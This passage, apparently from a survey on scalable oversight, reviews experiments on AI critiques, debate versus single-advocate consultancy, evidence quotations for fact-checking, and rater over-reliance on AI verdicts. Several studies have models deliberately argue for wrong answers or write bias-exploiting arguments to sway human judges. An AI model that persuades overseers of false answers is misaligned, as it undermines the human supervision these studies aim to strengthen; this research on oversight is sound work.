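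Wen and colleagues also ran a version in which people wrote the answers and the critiques. On mathematics, accuracy rose from 82.5% with two human answers to 90.6% when participants also saw two human critiques. A majority vote among people who saw only the answers, with about the same total effort, reached 86.6%, so the critiques seem to have helped more than extra opinions alone would have. These questions were easier than the ones in the experiment with models, so the results can't be compared directly, but the larger gain from human critiques fits what Saunders and colleagues found three years earlier.

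Wen and colleagues then added another layer, in which the model critiqued its own critiques before a person decided. They had expected each layer to make the person's task easier. Accuracy kept rising in the experiments with human critiques, but with the model's critiques it fell in all three cases in the table, by 1.6 to 4.7 points.

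## Debate transcripts: what judges gain from hearing both sides

When a rater reads a critique, nobody answers the critic, so an invented flaw goes unchallenged unless the rater spots it. In a debate, an opponent has the task of challenging it. Two debaters argue opposing sides, each trying to win, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this format for supervising AI systems. In the experiments below, the judge is a human rater, not an LLM.

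### From two answers to a verdict

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset that Bowman and colleagues had also used. The debaters could read the whole story, but the rater could read none of it. Each question had two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often marked as the best distractor.

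The rater first reads the question and states how likely she thinks each answer is. Each debater receives one of the answers at random and has to defend it, right or wrong. Both write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can tailor an opening to the other's. Then the rater and the two debaters take turns, and the rater can ask questions or say what still puzzles her. The software held back each pair of speeches until both were finished, because the debater with the wrong answer often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed which answer was wrong.

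A speech could contain up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted any passage copied word for word from the story, so the rater knew that those words were genuine. Everything else was a debater's claim. After each round she gave new probabilities and chose whether to continue. Her last probabilities were the verdict, and they earned her a score of

log₂(p) − 0.05t

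where p is the probability she gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. The best strategy under this rule is to report what she really believes. The penalty for continuing discourages her from prolonging the debate until the debaters have revealed most of the story. Each debater's score was log₂ of the probability she gave to his answer, so he could gain only by persuading her.

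A judge could label a model's output by reading the transcript of a debate in which one debater argues that the output is correct and the other argues that it is not. For a preference label, each debater could defend one of two outputs.

An opponent might help a rater by quoting evidence the rater wouldn't know to ask for. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a pilot in a story wants to go home. One argues that she doesn't and accurately quotes her saying, "I'm never going back to Earth." A rater who saw only that line would probably believe him. His opponent then quotes the next sentence, in which the pilot laughs and starts packing.

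Irving and colleagues' case for debate assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. That may not hold if the refutation is too long or technical for the rater to follow, or if the debater with the right answer overlooks the decisive passage. They also intended debate as a way to train models, since a model that learns from verdicts should stop making claims that an opponent can refute. The experiments with human raters tested only whether a transcript helps the person who reads it, which is what matters for labels. They did not train debaters on verdicts.

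### The single adviser as a baseline

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the rater talks to only one advocate, the consultant. Like a debater, the consultant must defend an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues doubled the length limits for the consultant's speeches so that the rater could get as much text per round as from two debaters. The consultant knows as much as a debater and tries as hard to persuade, so any difference in the rater's accuracy between the two formats should come from the opponent's presence in debate.

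Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. If raters can't tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, the model may learn to sound truthful. But consultancy is a harsh baseline. A model that chooses its own answers is usually right more than half of the time, so trusting it would mislead users less often.

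Debate's advantage over consultancy also does not show that debate beats an unaided rater who can read the material. The QuALITY experiments could not have shown that it does, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Those readers' answers helped decide what counted as correct, so a rater who sees only a debate can at best match them. Allowing for mistakes in the answer key, Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%.

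Debate could still be the better choice if reading everything is impossible or too expensive. The sessions averaged about 1,000 words, far fewer than a whole story. But if a developer wants labels for summaries of a ten-page report, a rater can read the report, so debate should be compared with a rater who has read it.

### Debates between people

The first experiments on QuALITY found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported them in two 2022 papers, *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, both of which used arguments written by people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes these as short debates without full access to the information. Their length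 may partly explain the results, because debaters who each speak once cannot answer a reply.

Michael and colleagues gave raters longer debates and skilled debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team, and the same people served as debaters and raters on different stories. Raters were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. If the sessions were independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, but they were not fully independent because several shared a story or question. The researchers added consultancy in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so practice may have affected the two formats differently.

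Raters in consultancies scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have received for answering 50:50 at the start and stopping. In debates they averaged −0.89. The scoring rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Before any penalty for length, a rater who always says 95% would average about −0.75 if she is right 84% of the time, but −1.18 if she is right 74% of the time. In both formats, raters were overconfident when they were most certain. In debates, they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

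Raters made mistakes for different reasons in the two formats. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the rater had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debate, the debater with the right answer had neglected important evidence. A quarter of the wrong debate verdicts came after a single round, before either side could reply, which fits the null result for one-turn debate. Each format had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so these percentages are rough.

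Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the advocate. Raters were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Raters rejected the wrong answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 was the consultant defending it, compared with 60% when a person was, so an opponent had little to add.

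### Debates between language models

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate helped raters when the debaters were models. The debaters used a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each speech. A second copy of the model, without access to the story, picked the draft most likely to persuade. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly, and raters were to trust only verified quotations. Every session lasted three rounds and both formats had the same 900-word limit, so raters could not stop too early or get more text from one format than the other.

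The 21 annotators were chosen from 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. They gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. They made fewer errors with debate both when they only read finished transcripts and when they could question the advocates. In debates, asking questions let them direct the debaters to points they were unsure about, but it did not improve their accuracy.

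Khan and colleagues also found that people given only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, compared with 88% after a debate. The 28-point difference is approximate because the 60% comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions. Random guessing would give 50%, so the wording of some answers probably made them easier to guess. For people who read the full text, Khan and colleagues cite 89% accuracy from QuALITY's makers and expect it to be higher on their own, filtered questions. Debate therefore brought raters close to the accuracy of people who had read the story, but not above it.

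Wrong verdicts had much the same causes as before. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the rater had failed to extract key evidence, and in 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A debate can only bring out a decisive passage if one of the debaters finds it, and raters were less accurate when Khan and colleagues used weaker models as debaters.

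Two results from these debates are useful to anyone collecting reference labels. In debates that raters read but did not take part in, discarding verdicts given with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Pooling six raters' verdicts on the same question, with more weight given to confident raters, raised accuracy to between 95% and 98%. Raters' errors were probably less correlated here than usual, because the stories are fictional and raters had no prior opinions about them.

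### Claims on which people already have opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already disagree. Their 68 participants judged whether factual claims about COVID-19 were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The advocates were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. Participants gave a verdict before and after the session.

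| Accuracy | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The abstract gives improvements of 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 for sceptics, which are the differences between debate and consultancy after the session. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate relative to their own first verdicts. The mainstream group's difference is so large mainly because consultancy made their verdicts worse. The sceptics' difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

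These results also show how much the comparison depends on a consultant who is wrong half of the time. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy separately for sessions in which the consultant was right and wrong. Combining their figures, participants were correct after 84% of sessions with a right consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If they had responded in the same way to a consultant who was right on a share q of claims, their accuracy would have been

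0.84q + 0.37(1 − q)

which reaches debate's 70.1% when q is about 0.70. An adviser who was right more often than that would have served them better on average than the debate did. They might also have trusted a better adviser more, which would have raised the first number and lowered the second. Debate has the clearer advantage when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is.

The first verdict is also a weak stand-in for unaided rating. A session took about 11 minutes, and the experiment had no condition in which people spent that time looking up the claim themselves.

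### Starting from a false belief

Carro and colleagues used the strongest debaters in these experiments, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model's advantage over the judges was its knowledge of ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft, rather than access to a hidden story. Each participant judged only one debate and was not allowed to look anything up.

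One debate was about US policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then given up because the idea was not viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French airliner, had entered commercial service in 1976. The second replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A rater who remembers Concorde can settle the matter, but other raters have to decide which debater to believe because no software verifies the claims.

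Before the debate, participants said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted about half of the participants to start with the false belief. The topics were obscure enough that the split was already nearly even, and where it was not, the researchers removed people at random from the larger group. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read three short speeches from each debater, and chose again.

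Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The gain is harder to interpret because the judges started below chance. The 92 people began with 38 correct verdicts and ended with 53, while guessing would have given about 46. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, it would still have produced about half of the improvement. The final result is not clearly better than guessing either, since 92 coin tosses would give 53 or more correct verdicts about 9% of the time.

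However, confusion can't explain who changed their minds, because the debates moved people towards the right answer more often than away from it. If everyone had guessed, about 19 of the 38 people who started with the right answer would have switched to the wrong one, but only 4 did. Of the 54 who started with the wrong answer, 19 corrected it.

The low start also inflates the gain. Two other groups read debates and gave second verdicts before a group discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, and neither change was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from about 48% to about 59%. A gain of 10 points is probably a better estimate of the debates' effect than the 16 points in the abstract.

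The comparison with consultancy is also weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The two groups started 10 points apart, and the consultancy group had more people with the true general belief (48 of 80, against 47 of 92). After the sessions, the debate group was ahead by 8.8 points, a difference that would arise by chance about a quarter of the time in groups of this size. The pattern of changed minds is better evidence for debate. In consultancy, 16 people moved to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, about what one would expect if they followed whichever side the consultant argued for.

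Most people who began with the false general belief were still wrong after the debate, though their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Accuracy among people who began with the true belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and combined their verdicts, giving confident people more weight. These groups were right 86% of the time when most members had started with the true belief, but only 44% of the time when most had started with the false one. A majority vote among raters who share a false belief would put many wrong labels into a reference standard, even if each rater had read a debate.

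To test whether the correction spread, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people about a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one, which was not significantly better than chance. Because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% for questions the debate did cover, the researchers suggest that the benefit carries over. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the data also fit no carry-over at all.

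Two features of the design limit what it can show about real outputs. First, a debater assigned a false specific statement also had to defend the false general one, such as the claim that no reliable supersonic aircraft exists. A debater who could concede the general point and lie only about the detail would be harder to catch. Second, the researchers wrote the statements themselves from specialist sources and did not have experts check them.

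Raters can also respond to how a side argues. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 369 people in which arguments written to exploit cognitive biases shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

### Hidden information and the contest

A debate gives a rater information she didn't have, and it sets two advocates against each other so that each can expose the other's errors. Comparing the results helps to separate these two effects.

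| Study | Advocates | Before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% (other questions) | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61.4% and 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3% and 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

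Where the third column has two figures, the first is for the consultancy group. The "about 50%" reflects the nearly even odds that raters in Michael and colleagues' study gave before hearing any arguments.

In four of the five rows, raters were about 9 or 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Accuracy after debate varies far more, from 58% to 88%. It is high in the two studies where advocates could show raters verified passages from a text the raters couldn't see. With human advocates, a single adviser raised accuracy from about 50% to 74%, and adding an opponent raised it to 84%. In Khan and colleagues' study, the corresponding gains were 18 and 10 points. So roughly two-thirds of the gain on QuALITY came with a single adviser, even though that adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. This part of the gain comes mostly from the adviser passing on hidden information,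 which a rater who could read the story would not need.

The 10-point gain from having an opponent on QuALITY also comes partly from information. Raters' most common mistake in consultancy was failing to extract evidence that the consultant was holding back, and an opponent has an incentive to supply that evidence. The amount of text cannot explain the gain, because Michael and colleagues' debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and their consultancies 5.8%. Raters did better in debate, where someone trying to prove the other side wrong had chosen part of the text they saw. Michael and colleagues suggest that debate also helps in a way that consultancy cannot, because when a well-informed opponent fails to refute a claim, the rater has a reason to believe it even without a quotation.

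Verified quotations seem to matter more than the arguments around them. When Khan and colleagues used a model as judge, accuracy fell if the debaters couldn't quote the text and was highest if they could only quote it. If people respond the same way, a rater might do better with the best quotations from each side than with the full transcript. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, which included a two-sided condition, tested something closer to that kind of help.

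The COVID-19 and technology experiments show more clearly what debate itself adds, because raters had no hidden document to learn about, although the debaters still told them facts they didn't know. In both experiments, a single adviser produced no average gain, since the effects of right and wrong advisers roughly cancelled out. When the adviser had an opponent, raters gained about 7 points over their first impressions on COVID-19 claims and about 10 on the technology questions. These are the gains to expect when a rater can already open the source or search for the facts, though they may be too high, because the raters in both experiments started from their existing beliefs and hadn't checked anything.

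## Retrieved evidence: helping raters check facts

In the debates about stories, raters seemed to gain more from verified quotations than from the arguments around them. An assistant can also supply quotations without a debate, by searching the web or a document for passages about a claim. The rater reads the passages and decides whether the claim is true. Many assistants also explain what the passages imply and give a verdict. This saves the rater work, but it also lets her adopt the verdict without checking it.

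### From a sentence to a verdict

Jain and colleagues used one model both as the automated judge of their 1,918 sentences and as an assistant for their raters. In one published output, the model checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. It first splits the sentence into the claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant part of a person's daily needs. It then searches the web for each claim and gets about five results per search, each with a short extract from the page. It selects the most useful quotations from these extracts, and each quotation must match the page word for word. One quotation gives the vitamin C content of strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g, and another gives the adult requirement as 40 mg a day.

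The model then explains what the quotations imply for each claim. Because 58.8 mg is more than a day's requirement, it labels the second claim accurate. A sentence counts as accurate only if all its claims do. Of the model's 50 runs on each sentence, about 33 on average had the right format. Its confidence is the share of those runs that reached the most common verdict. If 20 of 33 runs end in "accurate", the verdict is "accurate" with 61% confidence. These confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

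Researchers can choose which of these layers to show a rater: the search results, the quotations, the reasoning, the verdicts and the confidence. The choice matters for the strawberry output, where a third quotation, from a paper on berries, gives a general range of 5 to 50 mg per 100 g for fresh strawberries. This conflicts with the figure of 58.8 mg, but the model's reasoning uses the higher figure and doesn't mention the conflict. A rater who read only the reasoning would see a simple calculation and a verdict with 95% confidence. If she read the quotations, she could notice the conflict and decide whether the lower figures would change the answer. The verdict is probably right here anyway, but the model could leave out a conflict in the same way when it is wrong.

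### Passages or explanations

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested passages and explanations separately. Their claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset whose contributors write claims from Wikipedia to fool other people. Half of the claims were true, and each took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to check. Each of the 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims under one of five conditions, with 16 people per condition.

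One group saw only the claim. A second group also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search program found in Wikipedia. A third saw a short explanation of whether the claim was true, which ChatGPT wrote based on the same ten paragraphs. A fourth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw the paragraphs together with the third group's explanation. The third group's explanations gave the correct verdict on 78% of the claims.

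| What the rater saw | Accuracy | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% | |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

The third and fourth columns split the claims by whether the one-sided explanation had the correct verdict, even for groups that never saw that explanation. The two approximate figures come from weighting those columns by ChatGPT's 78% accuracy.

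People were almost as accurate on average with passages as with one-sided explanations, and explanations took less than half the time. But people who read explanations agreed with them 87% of the time when they were right and 65% of the time when they were wrong. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, these people were less accurate than people who had seen neither, while people with passages were slightly better than chance.

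No group was more accurate than ChatGPT alone, which scored 78%, so average accuracy is a poor reason to choose either kind of help. For a reference standard, the stronger reason to prefer passages is that raters who read them repeat fewer of the model's mistakes. A judge built on a similar model may make the same mistakes, and it would be marked correct wherever the labels contain them.

Raters who saw both sides were less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but when the one-sided explanation was right, they did worse than raters who saw only that explanation. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT ranked him third when it argued for the claim and fifth when it argued against it, citing Wikipedia both times. A rater who can't see the page has no good way to choose between the two explanations, and some raters chose the wrong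 one. Two-sided explanations were not significantly better than passages in either column.

Raters cited a self-contradiction in about 41% of the cases in which they overruled a wrong one-sided explanation. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about the burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then listed facts that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so raters who have only an explanation would find fewer such clues.

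Si and colleagues found that also seeing the passages helped people catch wrong explanations only slightly. The improvement, from 35% to 43%, could easily be due to chance, and people did better with passages alone. *Show me the evidence* (2026) tested explanations again with 208 crowdworkers, who saw a model's verdict on a claim and how certain the model was. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the study, explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations. However, all participants saw the verdict, so we can't tell from the comparison how much it misled them.

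### Comparing passages with the full source

The 14-point gain from passages in Si and colleagues' study should be interpreted with some caution, because they discouraged participants from looking anything up. People who saw only the claim were mostly guessing. The experiment therefore compares having evidence with having none, whereas a developer's raters can usually search for themselves or open the source.

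In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), participants checked short answers that a model had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. All the model's real answers were correct, so the researchers had it produce plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw. The comparison group had the full article. A second group had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third had an explanation from a model told to justify the answer.

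Participants with the three paragraphs were about as accurate as those with the full article, and faster. Participants with explanations were also faster, but caught fewer of the wrong answers. This is a hard test of explanations because the model was told to defend wrong answers, although it sometimes argued against them. The result for passages is easier to apply, since a good selection seems to save time without making labels more accurate when people can read the source. Irons and colleagues suggest that raters may do better with the full article for complicated answers, such as a list of recommended actions.

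A selection of passages can also leave out evidence a rater needs. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for only 81.5% of the claims. When some was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and raters also did worse, whichever kind of help they had.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues made a more realistic comparison, because their unaided raters could search the web. Individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 1,918 sentences, their majority vote on 80.6%, and the AI alone on 87.7%. If people had rated everything, they would have replaced many correct AI labels with wrong ones. The researchers therefore used the AI's confidence to look for a subset of sentences on which people did better than the AI.

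Their rule was to accept the AI's label when its confidence was above 62% and to use the raters' majority vote otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of unaided raters 71.3%. From the published percentages, the AI must have been right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638 sentences, and people on about 200 of the 280. The combined accuracy is

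(1,513 + 200) / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%

which is 1.6 points better than the AI alone (p = 0.012). The rule works because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences where the AI was unsure. If people and the AI had found the same sentences equally hard, there would have been nothing to gain.

Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the measured gain is somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

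### Which layers helped

In a second set of experiments, Jain and colleagues tested whether the assistant could make people more accurate on sentences where it had low confidence. They divided raters into ten groups: one worked unaided, eight saw different selections of the layers, and one saw two complete outputs supporting opposite verdicts, similar to a single-round debate. They warned all the assisted groups in the instructions that the assistant could be wrong.

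The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences. There were too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help. One chart's caption gives 69.3% for unaided raters, but the rest of the paper gives 67.3%. Only 67.3% fits the split between sentences the AI got right and those it got wrong.

| What the rater saw | All 280 sentences | AI right (about 169) | AI wrong (about 111) |
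|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Everything except confidence | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

The figure of 45% is a calculation from the other two figures in its row.

Only search results with quotations produced a significant improvement over working unaided (p = 0.023). With these, raters did better on sentences that the AI had got right and no worse on those it had got wrong. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, they followed the AI much more often, which raised their accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong, so the overall gain was small. Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict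 and confidence without the reasoning.

On easier sentences, where the AI is usually right, following it would do more good than harm. By these figures, the fuller output would help raters more than quotations if the AI were right on at least about three-quarters of the sentences. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller forms of assistance did better than quotations when the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than the people it was helping.

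The quotations did no harm even when the AI was wrong, even though the model had selected them in the same run that led to its wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence can still be useful when the model misinterprets it. A rater could then reach the right answer from the same quotations, as long as the verdict hadn't already persuaded her otherwise.

Extra time doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Every kind of assistance made raters slower, and those given only search results took the longest but were hardly more accurate than unaided raters. The quotations may have helped because the model had already picked out the few useful lines from a long list of results. This explanation is tentative because the difference in accuracy between raters given quotations and those given only search results wasn't statistically significant.

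The evidence for quotations is also weaker than the p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine kinds of assistance with the unaided group. If none of them had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would show a difference this large. In another experiment, the researchers reran three of the conditions and offered raters a bonus of an hour's pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations were right on 72.4% of sentences and unaided raters on 68.9%. The difference was in the same direction as before, but it was smaller and not significant (p = 0.35).

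The bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still followed its mistakes, presumably because they were trying to be accurate and believed the AI was right.

Raters did significantly worse with the two opposing outputs than with quotations (p = 0.003). This was a poor version of debate, since the model had not been trained to argue both sides and neither side could answer the other. Raters also had to read twice as much text as with any other kind of assistance. They did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI was right or wrong, so many of them may have ignored the outputs.

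### The combined accuracy of 91.3%

Jain and colleagues then repeated the condition with search results and quotations to collect enough ratings for majority votes. Combining these votes with the AI's labels gave 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for unaided votes and 87.7% for the AI alone. This is the paper's main evidence that people and AI can do better together on a task where the AI is more accurate than people.

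If people again decided the 280 sentences, an accuracy of 91.3% means that they were right on about 238 of them, or 85%. The unaided votes in the first wave were right on 71.3%. The difference of about 14 points is more than twice the 6 points that individual raters gained from quotations in the second wave, so something else probably contributed, most likely practice. The researchers opened the repeat experiment to everyone who had taken part before, and they acknowledge that this may be one reason why accuracy was so high. The increase from 89.3% to 91.3% is therefore probably due to both the quotations and the raters' greater experience.

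### Practice as a rival to assistance

The third wave separated the two effects better because Jain and colleagues ran an unaided condition and three assisted ones at the same time, on all 1,918 sentences, with raters from the same pool. Unaided accuracy had risen to 82.7% in this wave, as the first section reported.

That 82.7% covers the whole set, including the many sentences that the AI found easy, so it can't be compared with the 73.3% that raters reached with quotations in the second wave. On the 280 difficult sentences alone, unaided raters were right 74.1% of the time in the third wave, up from 67.3% in the second. This increase of 6.8 points is slightly larger than the 6.0 points that quotations had added.

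Quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Combining the AI's labels with majority votes gave an accuracy of 90.5% when raters had seen quotations and 90.3% when they had worked unaided, a difference of about four sentences in 1,918. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the difficult sentences, significantly fewer than unaided raters (p = 0.004). Using their votes lowered the combined accuracy to 88.9%.

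One possible explanation is that practice and quotations help in the same way. A new rater may not know what to search for or which websites to trust, and the assistant's quotations make up for that. Once she has learned to find good evidence herself, the quotations add little, while a wrong verdict from the assistant can still mislead her. The experiment didn't test this directly.

Practice may also not fully explain the improvement. Jain and colleagues did not randomly assign how much experience raters had, and better raters may have been more likely to come back. Some had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. The size of the improvement is unclear for majority votes too. For unaided votes in the first wave, the paper's main text gives 80.6%, while an appendix gives 84.7%. The figure for the third wave is 85.8%, so the improvement was either about 5 points or about 1.

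When practised raters labelled the whole set, without any routing by confidence, those with assistance were more accurate than those without it but less accurate than the AI. The quotations did not help on the difficult sentences, where the developer most needed human judgment.

Letting raters practise with the assistant may not give a developer both benefits. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people judged whether pairs of news headlines and images were real and discussed their judgments with an AI system over a month. They did 21% better during the assisted sessions, but by the fourth week their unaided performance on new items was 15.3% worse than at the start. Boredom could account for some of the decline, and discussing a headline with a chatbot is different from reading quotations. But if raters learn by searching for evidence themselves, an assistant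 that always does the searching could prevent them from learning. A developer could check for this by regularly giving raters some unaided items.

### Harder claims and doubtful golden labels

Jain and colleagues tested one assistant, built on a 2024 model, with online workers they had screened for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. They had the workers judge single sentences rather than whole answers because accurate golden labels were easier to collect for sentences. Raters often have to judge much longer outputs, in which a claim may depend on several sources or on technical knowledge.

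Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, studied claims of that kind by asking PhD-level specialists to check statements in long AI-written research reports on topics in their own fields. The researchers already knew the correct labels for some of the statements. Working unaided, the specialists labelled only 60.8% of those statements correctly.

The specialists then reviewed the labels with the help of AI systems. Whenever a system's verdict differed from the current label, the specialist read the verdict and its supporting evidence and decided whether the case for it was stronger than the case for the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy had risen to 90.9%. Seeing an AI's verdicts and reasoning had made Jain and colleagues' raters do worse on difficult sentences. These specialists may have coped better because they knew the subject, or because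 they always saw the AI's case next to the reasons for the current label.

The AI's evidence accounts for only part of the 30-point increase. The specialists were reviewing labels they had already given, and a second look can reveal mistakes without any help. Four out of five of the statements with known answers also contained a planted error, so a specialist who became more suspicious between rounds would have scored higher, although she would also have rejected more true statements in an ordinary report.

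Since specialists make mistakes, some golden labels in the other experiments may also be wrong. For *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judged whether claims were factual. Their agreement score was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. One claim said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some were still in place.

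Jain and colleagues counted their AI as wrong whenever it disagreed with the golden label, which happened on about 111 of the 280 difficult sentences. The share of mistaken labels among these could be much lower than in *NewsBench*, since their golden raters had special training and the claims were simpler. But wherever the AI was right and the label wrong, a rater who accepted the AI's verdict would have counted as over-relying on it, which would have made verdicts and reasoning look more harmful than they were. Jain and colleagues don't say how many of these sentences they included when they checked golden labels by hand.

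## Why raters follow wrong help, and what reduces it

A rater who sees an AI's verdict usually becomes more accurate where the verdict is right and less accurate where it is wrong. Her average accuracy then depends on how often the AI is right. Let q be the share of items on which it is right, G the percentage points of accuracy that raters gain on those items, and L the points they lose on the others. The net gain from the help is

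qG − (1 − q)L

and it is zero when

q = L / (G + L)

In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the break-even point for raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts was about 52%, not far below the AI's 60.5% accuracy on difficult sentences.

Skilled raters have more to lose. For a rater who copies every verdict, the break-even point is her own unaided accuracy.

An average gain can also hide a large loss on the hardest items. In an invented example, the gain from correct help is G = 10 and the loss from wrong help is L = 30, so help must be right on 75% of items to break even. The assistant is right on 95% of 800 easy outputs but only 40% of 200 hard ones.

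| | Assistant right | Change in accuracy | Change in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy outputs | 95% | +8 points | +64 |
| 200 hard outputs | 40% | −14 points | −28 |
| All 1,000 | 84% | +3.6 points | +36 |

A developer who accepts the AI's labels on easy outputs and sends only the hard ones to people would get the 14-point loss and none of the gain. Reporting only the average would hide this loss and make the AI's help look beneficial.

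### Measuring reliance

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate over-reliance from under-reliance. Each requires people to answer both before and after they see the advice.

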